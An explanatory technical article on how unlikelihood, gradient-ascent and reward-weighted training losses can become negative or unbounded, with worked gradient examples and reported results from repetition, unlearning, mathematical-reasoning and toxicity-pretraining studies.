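# Negative per-example losses in unlikelihood and reward-weighted training

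## What a negative loss on one example means

Training a language model usually means raising the probability it gives to the training text. Some methods also lower the probability of bad examples, such as a phrase the model keeps repeating, a toxic sentence, a wrong solution to a mathematics problem or a passage that a developer has to remove from the model. Each example contributes a number, its per-example loss, to the total that training minimises. This loss is never negative for ordinary training text, but it can be for a bad example, and the training curve may then cross zero and keep falling. Whether that matters depends on the formula for the loss.

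A language model takes a stretch of text as input and gives every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one) a raw score, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. It takes the exponential of each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_V))

Here z_i is the logit of token i and V is the vocabulary size. The resulting probabilities are positive and add up to 1. Log-loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the token in the training text. Gradient descent computes how the loss changes with each of the model's parameters and moves them all a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. Tuan and Wang (2024) start from this scheme in *A Gradient Analysis Framework for Rewarding Good and Penalizing Bad Examples* and then examine what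 happens when a penalty on bad text is added.

The standard unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p) for an unwanted token of probability p, is never negative. Neither is log-loss weighted by exp(reward / beta), because these weights are positive whatever the sign of the reward. The loss can be negative, with no lower bound, if log p itself is used as the loss or if log-loss is multiplied by a signed reward weight that is negative.

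### Where the minus sign comes from

The log-loss on a token is minus log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Because p is at most 1, log p is at most 0, so the log-loss is at least 0 and equals 0 only when p is 1. The same is true of a whole response, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and its log-loss is the sum of their log-losses. Log-loss on discrete tokens therefore gives a negative value only when it is multiplied by a negative number.

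The simplest multiplier is -1, which turns the usual loss, -log p, into log p. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) gives this loss for unlearning, the removal of chosen training data from a finished model. Minimizing the average of log p is the same as maximizing the log-loss on the unwanted data, so the method is called gradient ascent. Using a reward of -0.5 as the multiplier halves the loss, to -1.15 at p = 0.1.

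| Probability p of the bad token | Loss, log p | Push on its logit, 1 - p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | -0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | -2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | -4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | -13.82 | 0.999999 |

Each further tenfold drop in p lowers the loss by another 2.30, without limit. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) makes the equivalent point about ascent on log-loss, which never reaches a maximum because log-loss has no upper limit as p nears 0. Training can keep reducing p by lowering the logit of the bad token or raising the logits of the others, and gradient descent on log p does both at once.

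### What one step does to the logits

Write p and z for the probability and logit of the bad token. Taking the logarithm of the softmax gives

log p = z - log(exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_V))

The derivative of the second part with respect to any logit z_j is exp(z_j) divided by the sum, which is p_j. The derivative of the first part is 1 for the bad token's logit and 0 for the others. So the gradient of log p is 1 - p for the bad token's logit and -p_j for every other logit z_j.

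A gradient descent step with learning rate η lowers the bad token's logit by η(1 - p) and raises every other logit by ηp_j. The fall, shown in the last column of the table in units of η, is small while the token is likely and almost exactly 1 once it is rare. *CE-U* (2025), which proposes a different unlearning loss, treats this as a defect because the correction is weakest when the unwanted token is most likely and strongest when there is little left to correct. Zhang and colleagues trace the breakdown of gradient ascent to the same fact. In their toy classifier, an example that the model has already stopped predicting still produces a gradient of constant size, so the parameters can drift away at a steady speed.

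One step can be worked by hand for a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, where B is the bad token. The gradient of log p is -0.7 on A's logit, 0.8 on B's and -0.1 on C's. With a learning rate of 1 (far too large for real training, but it keeps the arithmetic short), the step adds 0.7 to A's logit, subtracts 0.8 from B's and adds 0.1 to C's. Adding a number to a logit multiplies its exponential, so the unnormalized probabilities become 0.7 × exp(0.7) = 1.4096 for A, 0.2 × exp(-0.8) = 0.0899 for B and 0.1 × exp(0.1) = 0.1105 for C. Dividing each by their sum, 1.6100, gives the new probabilities. The last column shows the result of a second step.

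| | Start | After one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.700 | 0.876 | 0.957 |
| B (bad) | 0.200 | 0.056 | 0.010 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.069 | 0.033 |
| Loss, log p of B | -1.61 | -2.89 | -4.62 |

C lost almost a third of its probability after one step and two thirds after two, even though it wasn't penalised and its logit rose. A's logit rose much more, so A gained all the probability B lost and some of C's as well.

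For small steps, the relative change in another token's probability p_j is η(p_j + p - S), where S is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens in the vocabulary. In the example S is 0.54, so A gains (0.7 + 0.2 is more than 0.54) and C loses (0.1 + 0.2 is less). S can never exceed the largest probability, so if the bad token is the most likely one, every other token gains. If the bad token is already very rare, only tokens with a probability above S gain, and in a peaked distribution that may be a single token.

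*Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) proves the logit part of this, that the most likely alternative token gets the largest logit increase. The thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the outcome the squeezing effect and finds that it is stronger when the bad token was already improbable, which is consistent with the rule above.

In a single context, good examples can undo the squeezing. If a good token is pushed up as strongly as a bad token is pushed down, the terms in p_j cancel, and only the good token's logit rises and the bad token's falls. But a good and a bad response share a context only up to the first token where they differ, so the terms don't cancel after that token. The thesis tests the effect of this with a tiny model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before it, trained on random sequences. Training on good sequences alone made the model's predictions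 flatter, while adding bad sequences with equal and opposite weights made them noticeably more peaked.

Whether this redistribution is harmful depends on what the likely alternatives are. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, count it as a benefit when the bad examples are a model's own wrong answers to mathematics problems, because it favours candidates that were already likely under the model. However, their analysis penalises the wrong token's probability p instead of log p, which multiplies the gradient by an extra factor of p, so the gradient shrinks towards zero as the token becomes rare.

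The hand calculation changes the logits directly, while real training changes the weights, which the model shares between all contexts. Training the weights makes the problem with log p worse, because the gradient on the logit never exceeds 1, but the gradient on a weight also depends on the other weights it passes through. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) shows that in feedforward networks, as ascent on log-loss approaches its maximum, the logits grow large and the weights and gradients can grow without bound.

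### Sign, floor and fading push

The sign of a loss has almost nothing to do with whether training runs away. Adding a constant to a loss can change its sign but not its gradient, because the derivative of a constant is zero. The loss log p + 20 stays positive until p drops below about 0.000000002, and it trains a model exactly as log p does, including the runaway. Ordinary log-loss minus 5 is negative for every token with a probability above 0.007, and it is as safe as ordinary log-loss. Zhang and colleagues use the fact that constants don't affect gradients when they show that another loss turns into log p in a limit. The two values still differ by terms that do not depend on the model's parameters, but the gradients agree.

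Negative values are also routine where a model predicts continuous quantities. There log-loss uses a probability density, and a density can exceed 1. A normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01 has a peak density of about 39.9, which gives a log-loss of -3.69 at the peak. Change the unit from metres to millimetres and every log-loss rises by 6.91, with no change in the predictions at all. The zero line is an accident of the units. (The harmlessness has a limit: a model that may shrink the standard deviation towards zero around a single data point has a loss without a floor.)

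Whether a loss has a lower bound matters more than whether it is negative, especially when a bad example is one term in a sum. Suppose a good example has a log-loss of 0.5 and a bad token, which contributes log p, has p = 0.01. The total is 0.5 - 4.61 = -4.11. Training can lower the good example's loss by at most 0.5, because log-loss stops at zero, but log p can fall without limit. If p falls to 0.000001 while the good example's log-loss rises to 5, the total drops to 5 - 13.82 = -8.82. Training therefore favours this outcome, even though the model has nearly lost the good example.

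*Elite-Weighted Supervised Fine-Tuning for Goal-Directed Molecular Optimization* (Wa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the general version for models that generate molecules. If even one example has a negative weight, and its unweighted loss is non-negative with no upper limit, the weighted sum has no lower limit. If no weight is negative, the sum stays at or above zero. In the paper's experiments, the training loss fell below zero and kept falling under signed weights, but stayed bounded under every other setting.

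The damage varied between models, though. Wa and colleagues scored three generators by how closely their best thousand molecules matched the shape of a target drug. For InVirtuoGen, signed weights improved the score by 0.003 over its usual optimiser, compared with 0.049 when they replaced the negative weights with zero. The two settings tied at a gain of 0.088 for SAFE-GPT, and signed weights did slightly better for GenMol, 0.012 to 0.010. When the loss has no lower bound, there is no best model for training to settle on. How far a run of limited length moves in the wrong direction depends instead on how strongly the negative weights push the model during training.

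### The gradient multiplier

To compare that push across methods it helps to measure it against a common standard. For a loss on a bad example, the gradient multiplier is the factor m in

gradient of the loss = m × gradient of log p

Training lowers the example's probability when m is positive and raises it when m is negative. At every probability, m is 1 for the loss log p and 0.5 for log-loss with a weight of -0.5. Ordinary log-loss on good text has m = -1. In all three cases, as in the logit arithmetic above, the target token's logit falls by ηm(1 - p) and each other token's logit rises by ηmp_j.

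For a loss that depends only on p, the chain rule gives m as p times the derivative of the loss with respect to p. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive the same factor, with the opposite sign, for losses on good text and describe it as a gate that sets how much each token counts. On bad text, m can approach zero as p does. A loss equal to p, as in the analysis by Zhu and colleagues, has m = p, and the unlikelihood loss has m = p / (1 - p). At p = 0.01 both multipliers are about 0.01, compared with 1 for log p.

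*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal test for whether a loss's push against an unwanted token fades. It calls a loss token-saturating if the size of its gradient on that token's logit stays under some bound that shrinks to zero as the token's probability p does. The loss log p fails this test because its gradient on the logit tends to 1 as p approaches zero.

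If a loss has a floor, its push m cannot stay above a fixed positive number as p shrinks, because each tenfold drop in p would then lower the loss by at least a fixed amount and send it to minus infinity. But a push that fades does not guarantee a floor. The loss -log(1 - log p) has m = 1 / (1 - log p), which fades slowly, to about 0.07 at p = 0.000001, and the loss still has no floor. The loss p - 1 is negative for every p below 1, but it has a floor at -1 and its push fades quickly, so it is about as harmless as a negative loss can be.

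For a response of many tokens, p is the probability of the whole response, and a multiplier computed from it applies equally to every token, including the good ones. The absolute size of m also matters less than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues point out that AdamW, a common optimiser, is insensitive to the overall scale of the loss, so halving m on every example in a run changes little. The size of m relative to the pull from the good examples does matter, as does whether m shrinks once the bad example has become improbable.

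## Unlikelihood training against repetition

Language models trained only with log-loss tend to repeat themselves. In *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) measured this on a model trained on Wikipedia articles, which continued passages by greedy decoding (always taking the most likely next token). One continuation, of a sentence about the languages in a song, soon contained only the word "Portuguese". Across the continuations, 43% of 4-grams (runs of four tokens) were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text.

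Unlikelihood training keeps the log-loss on the true next token and adds the unlikelihood loss, -log(1 - p), on each token that the model should not repeat, where p is the probability the model assigns to that token.

### Which tokens count as bad

The token-level version needs no labels. At each position in the training text, the negative candidates are all the tokens that have already appeared, except the true next token. If the text so far is "the cat sat on the" and the next word is "mat", the candidates are "the", "cat", "sat" and "on". Common words are almost always among the candidates, so the penalty also works against the model's habit of overusing them. The loss at one position is

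loss = -log p(true token) - α × (sum of log(1 - p(c)) over all candidates c)

The weight α sets the strength of the penalty. Lin, Han and Joty (2021) report in *Straight to the Gradient* that Welleck and colleagues recommend α = 1.

The token-level version penalises the model only in contexts that people wrote, whereas repetition builds up when the model is conditioned on its own output. The sequence-level version therefore applies the penalty to generated text. The model continues a 50-token passage greedily for 100 tokens, and a generated token becomes the negative candidate at its position if it belongs to an n-gram that has already occurred. These updates contain no log-loss, so Welleck and colleagues mix them with ordinary token-level updates, choosing each type with probability one half.

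### The loss and its push

Since p lies between 0 and 1, so does 1 - p. Its logarithm is therefore at most 0, and the minus sign makes the loss at least 0. The loss grows without limit as p approaches 1. Training pushes p toward 0, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0, whereas log p decreases without limit.

The loss's derivative with respect to the bad token's probability p is 1 / (1 - p). Multiplying it by p gives the gradient multiplier m = p / (1 - p), so the gradient with respect to the bad token's logit is m(1 - p) = p.

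| Probability p of the bad token | Unlikelihood loss | Multiplier m | Push on its logit, p | Push under log p, 1 - p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 999 | 0.999 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

The two losses have gradients of equal size at p = 0.5, and the gradient of one at p is the same size as the gradient of the other at 1 − p. If a token is already rare and training takes small steps, minimizing log p halves its probability in about the same number of steps each time. Under the unlikelihood loss, each halving takes about twice as many steps as the one before.

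The step has the same direction under both losses, because m changes only its length. In the vocabulary of A, B and C with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, one unlikelihood step against B at a learning rate of 1 lowers B from 0.2 to 0.149, whereas the log p step lowered it to 0.056. C still falls from 0.1 to 0.093. Unlikelihood training therefore still squeezes unlikely tokens, but the effect weakens as the bad token's probability falls.

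### The combined gradient

In practice the penalty acts together with the log-loss on the true token. Take α = 1 and a single candidate with probability q, and let k = 1 - q / (1 - q). In units of the learning rate, the derivation by Welleck and colleagues gives these changes for one descent step:

- the true token's logit rises by 1 - k × (its probability)
- the candidate's logit falls by 2q
- every other token's logit falls by k × (its probability)

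Log-loss alone is the case k = 1, where the candidate's logit falls by q. It already lowers the logit of every wrong token by that token's probability, and the penalty at α = 1 only doubles this reduction for the candidate, which largely explains why the method is well behaved.

The factor k is 0 at q = 0.5 and negative above it, so the logits of tokens other than the candidate and the true token switch from falling to rising as q passes 0.5. Suppose the candidate has probability 0.2, the true token 0.1 and a third token 0.7. Then k is 0.75, the true token's logit rises by 0.925 and the third token's falls by 0.525. If the candidate has probability 0.8 and the other two have 0.1 each, k is -3. The true token's logit then rises by 1.3, the third token's rises by 0.3 and the candidate's falls by 1.6. For other values of α, the switch happens at q = 1 / (1 + α).

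Above the threshold, the formula gives the true token's logit a rise of more than 1, and at α = 1 the token's probability rises too. Lin and colleagues argue that training will instead lower this probability, because the gradient on the logit gets larger as the token gets more likely and a lower probability would shrink it. But gradient descent is a method for reducing the loss, not the size of the gradient.

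*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) makes a better-founded complaint. When several candidates are penalized at once, the penalty on one raises the logits of the rest, so a candidate's logit may rise overall. At α = 1, a candidate's logit falls by its probability times (2 minus the sum of q / (1 - q) over the other candidates), where q is each other candidate's probability. If one other candidate has probability 0.8, that sum is at least 4, so the logit rises. This is mostly self-limiting, though. If any further candidates have negligible probability, the effect ends once the dominant candidate's probability drops below two thirds.

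### Where a negative number can come from

The unlikelihood loss can't go below zero, so a negative value labeled "unlikelihood" must be some other quantity, probably one of the following.

| Quantity behind the number | Range | What happens to the bad token |
|---|---|---|
| log(1 - p), maximised | minus infinity to 0 | becomes rare, as intended |
| log(1 - p), minimised by mistake | minus infinity to 0 | becomes more likely |
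| -log(1 - p + ε), with a small constant ε | about -ε to -log ε | becomes rare, as intended |
| log p, minimised | minus infinity to 0 | becomes rare, and the push never fades |

In the first case, the loss is negative without any bug. In their appendix, Welleck and colleagues write the objective with its sign flipped, as log p of the true token plus α times log(1 - p) of the candidate, and call it the "(negative)" loss. Anyone who logs this quantity sees negative numbers during a healthy run.

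If code drops the minus sign from the unlikelihood loss −log(1 − p), where p is the probability of the unwanted token, but still minimises the result, it trains the model to repeat. For any given p, the logged value is the same as when log(1 − p) is correctly maximised. Each step pushes the unwanted token's logit up in proportion to p, so the push grows as the model learns to repeat, and the loss has no lower bound. Over training, the logged value rises towards zero if the objective is correctly maximised and falls if the bug is present.

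Programmers add ε inside the logarithm to avoid taking the logarithm of zero. At p = 0 the loss is then -log(1 + ε), which is about -0.000001 for ε = 0.000001. This negative value is an artifact of ε and reaches only about -0.001 when summed over a thousand candidates. Clamping 1 - p to a minimum of ε instead keeps the loss from going negative, but the gradient is then zero for any token whose probability is above 1 - ε.

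The last row is a different loss that is also called unlikelihood. The paper that introduced direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training on pairs of better and worse answers, has a baseline called "Unlikelihood" that minimises log p of the worse answer. This baseline has all the problems of gradient ascent because it lacks the protection described here.

A different term can also make the total negative. *Implicit Unlikelihood Training* (Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin, 2021) added a reinforcement-learning term that rewards continuations for having few repeated 4-grams. It multiplies the log-loss of each continuation by its reward minus the batch average, so a continuation with more repetition than average contributes a negative loss with no lower bound. One variant minimised the sum of this term and the unlikelihood loss. On the small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language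 model, repetition under greedy decoding was 1.0% with the sum and 5.6% with unlikelihood alone. Perplexity, the exponential of the average log-loss on held-out text, was about the same, at 19.3 and 19.4 (lower is better). The signed term did no visible harm in that setting, where the continuations come fresh from the current model and half of the updates use ordinary log-loss.

### How well it works

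Welleck and colleagues trained a 16-layer Transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with over 100 million words. They trained for up to 150,000 updates, plus 1,500 more for the sequence-level version. They gave each model 50-token passages from the test set and had it generate the next 100 tokens, either greedily or with beam search, which tracks several partial continuations and picks the most probable.

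| Training | Repeated 4-grams, greedy | Repeated 4-grams, beam search | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss only | 44.2% | 52.3% | 25.64 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 28.3% | 33.6% | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level unlikelihood | 13.7% | 1.9% | 25.42 |
| Both | 5.8% | 1.3% | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.6% | 0.6% | |

The paper's headline 97% reduction in repetition compares beam search after unlikelihood training with greedy decoding before it. When the same decoding method is used before and after, the reduction is 87% for greedy decoding and a little over 97% for beam search. Most of the gain comes from the sequence-level updates, which do not increase perplexity when used alone.

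Crowdworkers saw two continuations of the same passage and chose the more natural one. They preferred the model with both penalties to the log-loss model in 82% of 50 comparisons. The model with only the token-level penalty won 57% of 30 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The log-loss model does better with nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the most likely tokens, or with repeated 4-grams blocked. Against these two decoding methods, the unlikelihood model won 59% and 60% of comparisons among crowdworkers, and neither result was statistically significant. A small group of language researchers, who didn't know which model was which, preferred it in 83% and 74% of comparisons. Human text beat it in 64% of comparisons.

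One side experiment was a fairly severe test of the loss's safety. Instead of repeated n-grams, Welleck and colleagues penalised a random 90% of all the tokens that the model generated. Validation perplexity rose from 24.6 to 26.5. Greedy continuations were at least as repetitive as before and used half as many distinct words, but training did not diverge.

Unlikelihood training raised perplexity more in some later tests. When Welleck and colleagues fine-tuned the medium-sized GPT-2, sequence-level unlikelihood cut greedy repetition to 4.2% but gave a perplexity of 18.5, compared with 15.8 for log-loss. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 with the token-level loss and saw perplexity rise from 13.2 to 16.1 at α = 1, and much higher still at α = 1.5. Some increase is to be expected because about half of all words in human text have already occurred within the preceding 128, so penalizing every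 earlier word also penalizes many reasonable choices.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned the small GPT-2 with the token-level loss and then the sequence-level one. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the model often produced ungrammatical runs of a single repeated token, so they had to lower the rate tenfold. At the lower rate, perplexity was 18.9, compared with 18.0 for log-loss, and greedy 4-gram repetition fell from 51% to 14%. They also plotted the probabilities that the model gave to its own output. Late in a continuation, no token had a high probability, and the chosen token was only slightly more probable than the alternatives. They attribute this to the sequence-level loss, which lowers the probability of repeated tokens without specifying what should replace them. Steps that are too large can spoil the text even when the loss has a lower bound and its gradient fades.

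Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) extended unlikelihood training to dialogue, where they used it to reduce copying, overused words and contradictions. Other researchers have tried it in pretraining on text with unwanted content.

### Confident, harmless tokens

The unlikelihood loss is strongest on tokens that the model considers nearly certain, where log p is weakest. This is desirable when a model is stuck repeating "Portuguese", but it is a problem if the penalised text also contains tokens that are nearly certain because they are correct, such as the comma in a list.

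Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, face this problem in mathematical reasoning. Their model writes a solution, and a frozen copy of the original model computes the probability of each token in it twice, first given only the problem and then given also an instruction to reason badly, for instance to take a shortcut and skip the check. Tokens that the instruction makes more likely count as bad. They worry that plain unlikelihood on such text is "catastrophic" for punctuation and spaces, with losses and gradients that explode as the token's probability p approaches 1.

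They multiply the penalty by a gate G, which is the token's probability with the bad instruction minus its probability without it, or zero if that difference is negative. They also pass the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns -log(1 - p) into 1 / (2 - p). The resulting penalty, G / (2 - p), lies between G/2 and G. Its push on the logit is G × p(1 - p) / (2 - p)², which peaks at G/8 when p = 2/3 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. For G = 1 and p = 0.999, the push is about 0.001, compared with 0.999 without the sigmoid.

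The claim about explosions is true of the loss and the multiplier m, but the push on the logit is still only p. Pei and colleagues derive the same result in their appendix, a push of G × p for the plain loss, which can never exceed 1. Rounding can still cause a literal explosion. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, every probability above about 0.998 rounds to 1. The loss is then infinite, and the chain rule multiplies an infinite derivative by zero, which gives no usable number. Computing in 32 bits or clamping 1 - p prevents nearly all of these failures.

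Plain unlikelihood can still penalize correct tokens. For a correct comma with p = 0.999, ordinary log-loss raises the logit with a gradient of magnitude 0.001, while plain unlikelihood lowers it with one of 0.999, about a thousand times as large. A long solution contains hundreds of such tokens, and their gradients add up in the shared weights. This could well damage a model's grammar even if no single gradient is large.

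The gate alone should prevent most of this. If a token has probability 0.99 without the bad instruction, the instruction can add at most 0.01, so G is at most 0.01. At the start of training, when the model still equals its frozen copy, the gated plain loss can't exceed 0.37 and goes to zero as p approaches 1. The sigmoid matters only if the model later becomes much more confident than the copy, and Pei and colleagues describe it as a failsafe for the gate. The gate is also far from a perfect filter. In a sample of 100 problems, it gave punctuation and connecting words, on average, 2.6 to 3.5 times the weight of mathematical tokens, compared with 3.9 and 5.4 times for two weighting schemes based on earlier work.

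Pei and colleagues trained three sizes of Qwen3, an open model family from Alibaba, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks without extended thinking mode. The full method raised average accuracy by 2.3 percentage points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 7.5 for the one with 4 billion and 6.0 for the one with 8 billion. The team plotted the distributions of the plain and squashed losses over real tokens but reports no training run with the plain loss, so the instability they warn of is inferred from the formula.

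They did observe a different instability. The full loss includes a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01, which keeps the model near its frozen copy. When they removed this penalty from the 4-billion-parameter run, the model drifted far from the copy, swung back and forth, and collapsed around step 120, even though the remaining loss is bounded below and its gradient on a token shrinks as that token becomes less likely. A likely reason is that the gradient shrinks only for tokens that have become unlikely, while the model writes new solutions at every step and tends to use tokens it considers likely. Without the KL penalty, no term in the loss raises any token's probability. Welleck and colleagues used the log-loss for this in half of their updates.

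The KL penalty can also make the per-token loss negative. Its value on a token is 0.01 × r × log(r / p), where r is the frozen copy's probability for the token and p is the trained model's. This is negative whenever p is greater than r, but it can't go below -0.0037. Its gradient is that of ordinary log-loss with a small positive weight.

In the appendix, Pei and colleagues describe an alternative version with no such floor. They treat the negative of the per-token loss as an advantage and train by policy gradient, so each token contributes a weight times log p, and the weight is positive for nearly every bad token. The best variant gained 5.0, 5.9 and 5.8 points for the three model sizes on four of the benchmarks, again with every solution newly sampled from the current model.

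## Pretraining with human preferences: unlikelihood and exponentiated reward weights

Unlikelihood training can use any method that identifies bad tokens, such as a repetition count or a classifier. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used classifiers and other automatic scorers to steer models from the first step of training. They compared unlikelihood with two methods that weight text by its reward and with some simpler alternatives.

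The models had 124 million parameters, the size of the small GPT-2, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens. The three tasks were avoiding toxic text, avoiding personal information such as email addresses, and writing Python code that follows the PEP8 style guide. A scorer gave each segment of the training data (a sentence of prose or a line of code) a reward R, which is never above zero. For toxicity, R is minus the segment's probability of being toxic, as estimated by the classifier Detoxify, so it lies between -1 and 0. For the other two tasks, R is minus the number of pieces of personal information, or of style violations, per character.

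### The objectives as losses

Korbak and colleagues write every objective as a quantity to maximise, as Welleck and colleagues did in their appendix, so the log terms in their formulas are zero or negative for good and bad text alike. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, uses the opposite convention for plain training, a loss of -log p. With the signs flipped in the same way, the three objectives that matter here are

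unlikelihood loss = sum over good segments of -log p(segment) + α × (sum over tokens in bad segments of -log(1 - p(token)))

RWR loss = sum over all segments of exp(R / β) × (-log p(segment))

AWR loss = α × (sum over all tokens of exp((R - V) / β) × (-log p(token))) + (1 - α) × (sum over all tokens of (V - R)²)

RWR stands for reward-weighted regression and AWR for advantage-weighted regression. Each probability is conditional on the text so far. In the first formula, a segment is good if its reward exceeds a threshold t, and α sets the strength of the penalty. In the third, V is the model's running estimate of the segment's reward R, produced by an extra output layer. The advantage is R - V, and α instead sets the balance between predicting text and predicting rewards.

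Every term in these sums is zero or positive, so none of the three losses can go below zero. Unlikelihood lowers the probability of a bad token, with a gradient that shrinks as that probability falls. RWR instead raises the probability of every segment in the data, however toxic, because its gradient multiplier, -exp(R / β), is negative for any reward. The text part of AWR does the same.

The simpler alternatives use ordinary log-loss. Filtering discards documents whose average reward is below a threshold. Conditional training puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each segment, and at generation time the model continues from the "good" marker.

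### Why the weights are exponentials

Using the toxicity reward R directly as a weight would not work. Since R is never positive, the loss on every segment, including the clean ones, would be zero or negative. Training would then lower the probability of all its text, faster for toxic sentences than for clean ones, and no term in the loss would raise it.

The exponential turns the same rewards into positive weights. For example, a toxic sentence might have a reward of -0.9 and a clean one a reward of -0.01, each with a log-loss of 20.

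| Weight | Toxic: weight | Toxic: loss | Clean: weight | Clean: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | -0.9 | -18 | -0.01 | -0.2 |
| exp(R / β), β = 1 | 0.407 | 8.1 | 0.990 | 19.8 |
| exp(R / β), β = 0.1 | 0.00012 | 0.0025 | 0.905 | 18.1 |

The exponential also makes the zero point of the reward irrelevant. Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies every weight by exp(c / β), which only rescales the loss. With raw rewards as weights, the same constant can change the sign of the loss on some examples and reverse the direction of their gradients. It can also remove negative losses. Adding 1 to the toxicity rewards, for example, would give the two sentences positive weights of 0.1 and 0.99. Exponentiation isn't the only way to avoid a negative loss, but it works without knowing the range of the rewards.

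The exponential was originally used to make rewards positive. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, taught robot arms to follow a path with little effort, using a method that treats rewards as unnormalised probabilities and so needs them to be positive. They write that linear rescaling is enough for bounded rewards. Their own reward was minus a squared measure of the motor command, which can be arbitrarily negative, so they needed a nonlinear transformation. They chose τ × exp(-τr), which falls as r rises, so r has to be read here as a quantity to be minimised. The parameter τ corresponds to 1 / β, and their algorithm adjusts it during learning.

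The "regression" in the name comes from the robot setting, where the policy was a normal distribution around a predicted motor command. For such a policy, minimising the weighted log-loss means fitting the commands already tried by weighted least squares, with more weight on those that went well. Negative weights could leave the loss without a minimum here too.

*Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) replaced the reward in the exponent with the advantage. *Q-Value Weighted Regression* (2021) describes the algorithm as alternating between collecting data and fitting two regressions, one for the policy and one for the expected return. Korbak and colleagues use a fixed set of text, so they drop the data collection and train the policy and the estimate of expected return together in one network.

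### What positive weights give up

A model that fits the weighted data perfectly still produces bad text, but less often than one trained without weights. Suppose 5% of the sentences that could follow some passage are toxic with a reward of -0.9, and the rest are clean with a reward of -0.01. With plain training, the model would write a toxic sentence 5% of the time. RWR multiplies the odds of a toxic sentence by the ratio of the toxic weight to the clean weight, which reduces the probability to 2.1% at β = 1 and about 1 in 140,000 at β = 0.1.

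For toxicity, Korbak and colleagues chose β = 1, so no weight is below exp(-1) ≈ 0.37. Even a perfect fit can therefore cut the average toxicity of a sentence by a factor of at most 2.7. Conditional training cut the toxicity of generated text about thirteenfold, so RWR had little chance of matching it at this setting.

The weights had even less effect on the other two tasks, where the chosen β was 10. A 50-character sentence with one email address has a reward of -0.02 and a weight of exp(-0.002), or 0.998, and with weights this close to 1, RWR is nearly the same as unweighted training.

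AWR compares each segment's reward R with V, the reward the model predicted at that point. In a hostile comment thread where V is -0.8, a toxic sentence with a reward of -0.9 gets a weight of exp(-0.1) = 0.90 at β = 1, so the model trains on it at nearly full weight. RWR would give it 0.41. A clean sentence in the same thread gets a weight of 2.2. V is estimated at each token, so once the first words of an insult make the reward predictable, V should approach R and the remaining words should get weights near 1. AWR therefore mainly discourages the shift from clean to toxic text. This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it leaves a model that can continue toxic text fluently.

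### How the objectives performed

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the same scorers as the training data. The misalignment score is the average of these scores, and lower is better. On toxicity, it was 0.0141 for plain training and 0.0011 for conditional training. Unlikelihood also greatly lowered the toxicity score, but it only slightly affected the score for personal information. RWR and AWR improved only slightly on plain training, and Korbak and colleagues call the two methods' performance "similar, rather poor".

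To measure general ability, the team estimated the KL divergence of each model's output distribution from that of GPT-3, a much larger OpenAI model. By this measure, RWR and AWR lost significant ability. Filtering was a strong method for alignment, but it lost the most ability on the personal information and code tasks. Conditional training gave the best trade-off between alignment and ability on toxicity, and no other method beat it on both in the remaining tasks.

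They also fine-tuned the models on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. The table gives average test scores, where higher is better, and the batch size used to pretrain the toxicity models. All the personal-information models used a batch size of 64.

| Objective | GLUE, toxicity models | GLUE, personal-information models | Batch size, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 72.1 | 72.1 | 64 |
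| Conditional training | 71.4 | 72.5 | 64 |
| Filtering | 71.0 | 71.4 | 64 |
| Unlikelihood | 68.8 | 72.9 | 64 |
| AWR | 66.0 | 72.7 | 1,024 |
| RWR | 58.2 | 70.1 | 1,024 |

The RWR toxicity model scored not far above a randomly initialised network, which scored 53.4. Its weights can hardly be the reason, since they lie between 0.37 and 1 and are close to 1 for ordinary sentences. The batch size is a more likely cause, though this is a guess. With a fixed number of training tokens, a batch sixteen times larger means a sixteenth as many updates, and RWR made them at the same learning rate as plain training. AWR used the same large batch with twice the learning rate and did better, and both methods were close to plain training on personal information, where the batch was small. However, Korbak and colleagues tuned the batch size separately for each objective by training loss, so smaller batches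 presumably did worse on that measure. Even so, the result is weak evidence against exponentiated weights themselves.

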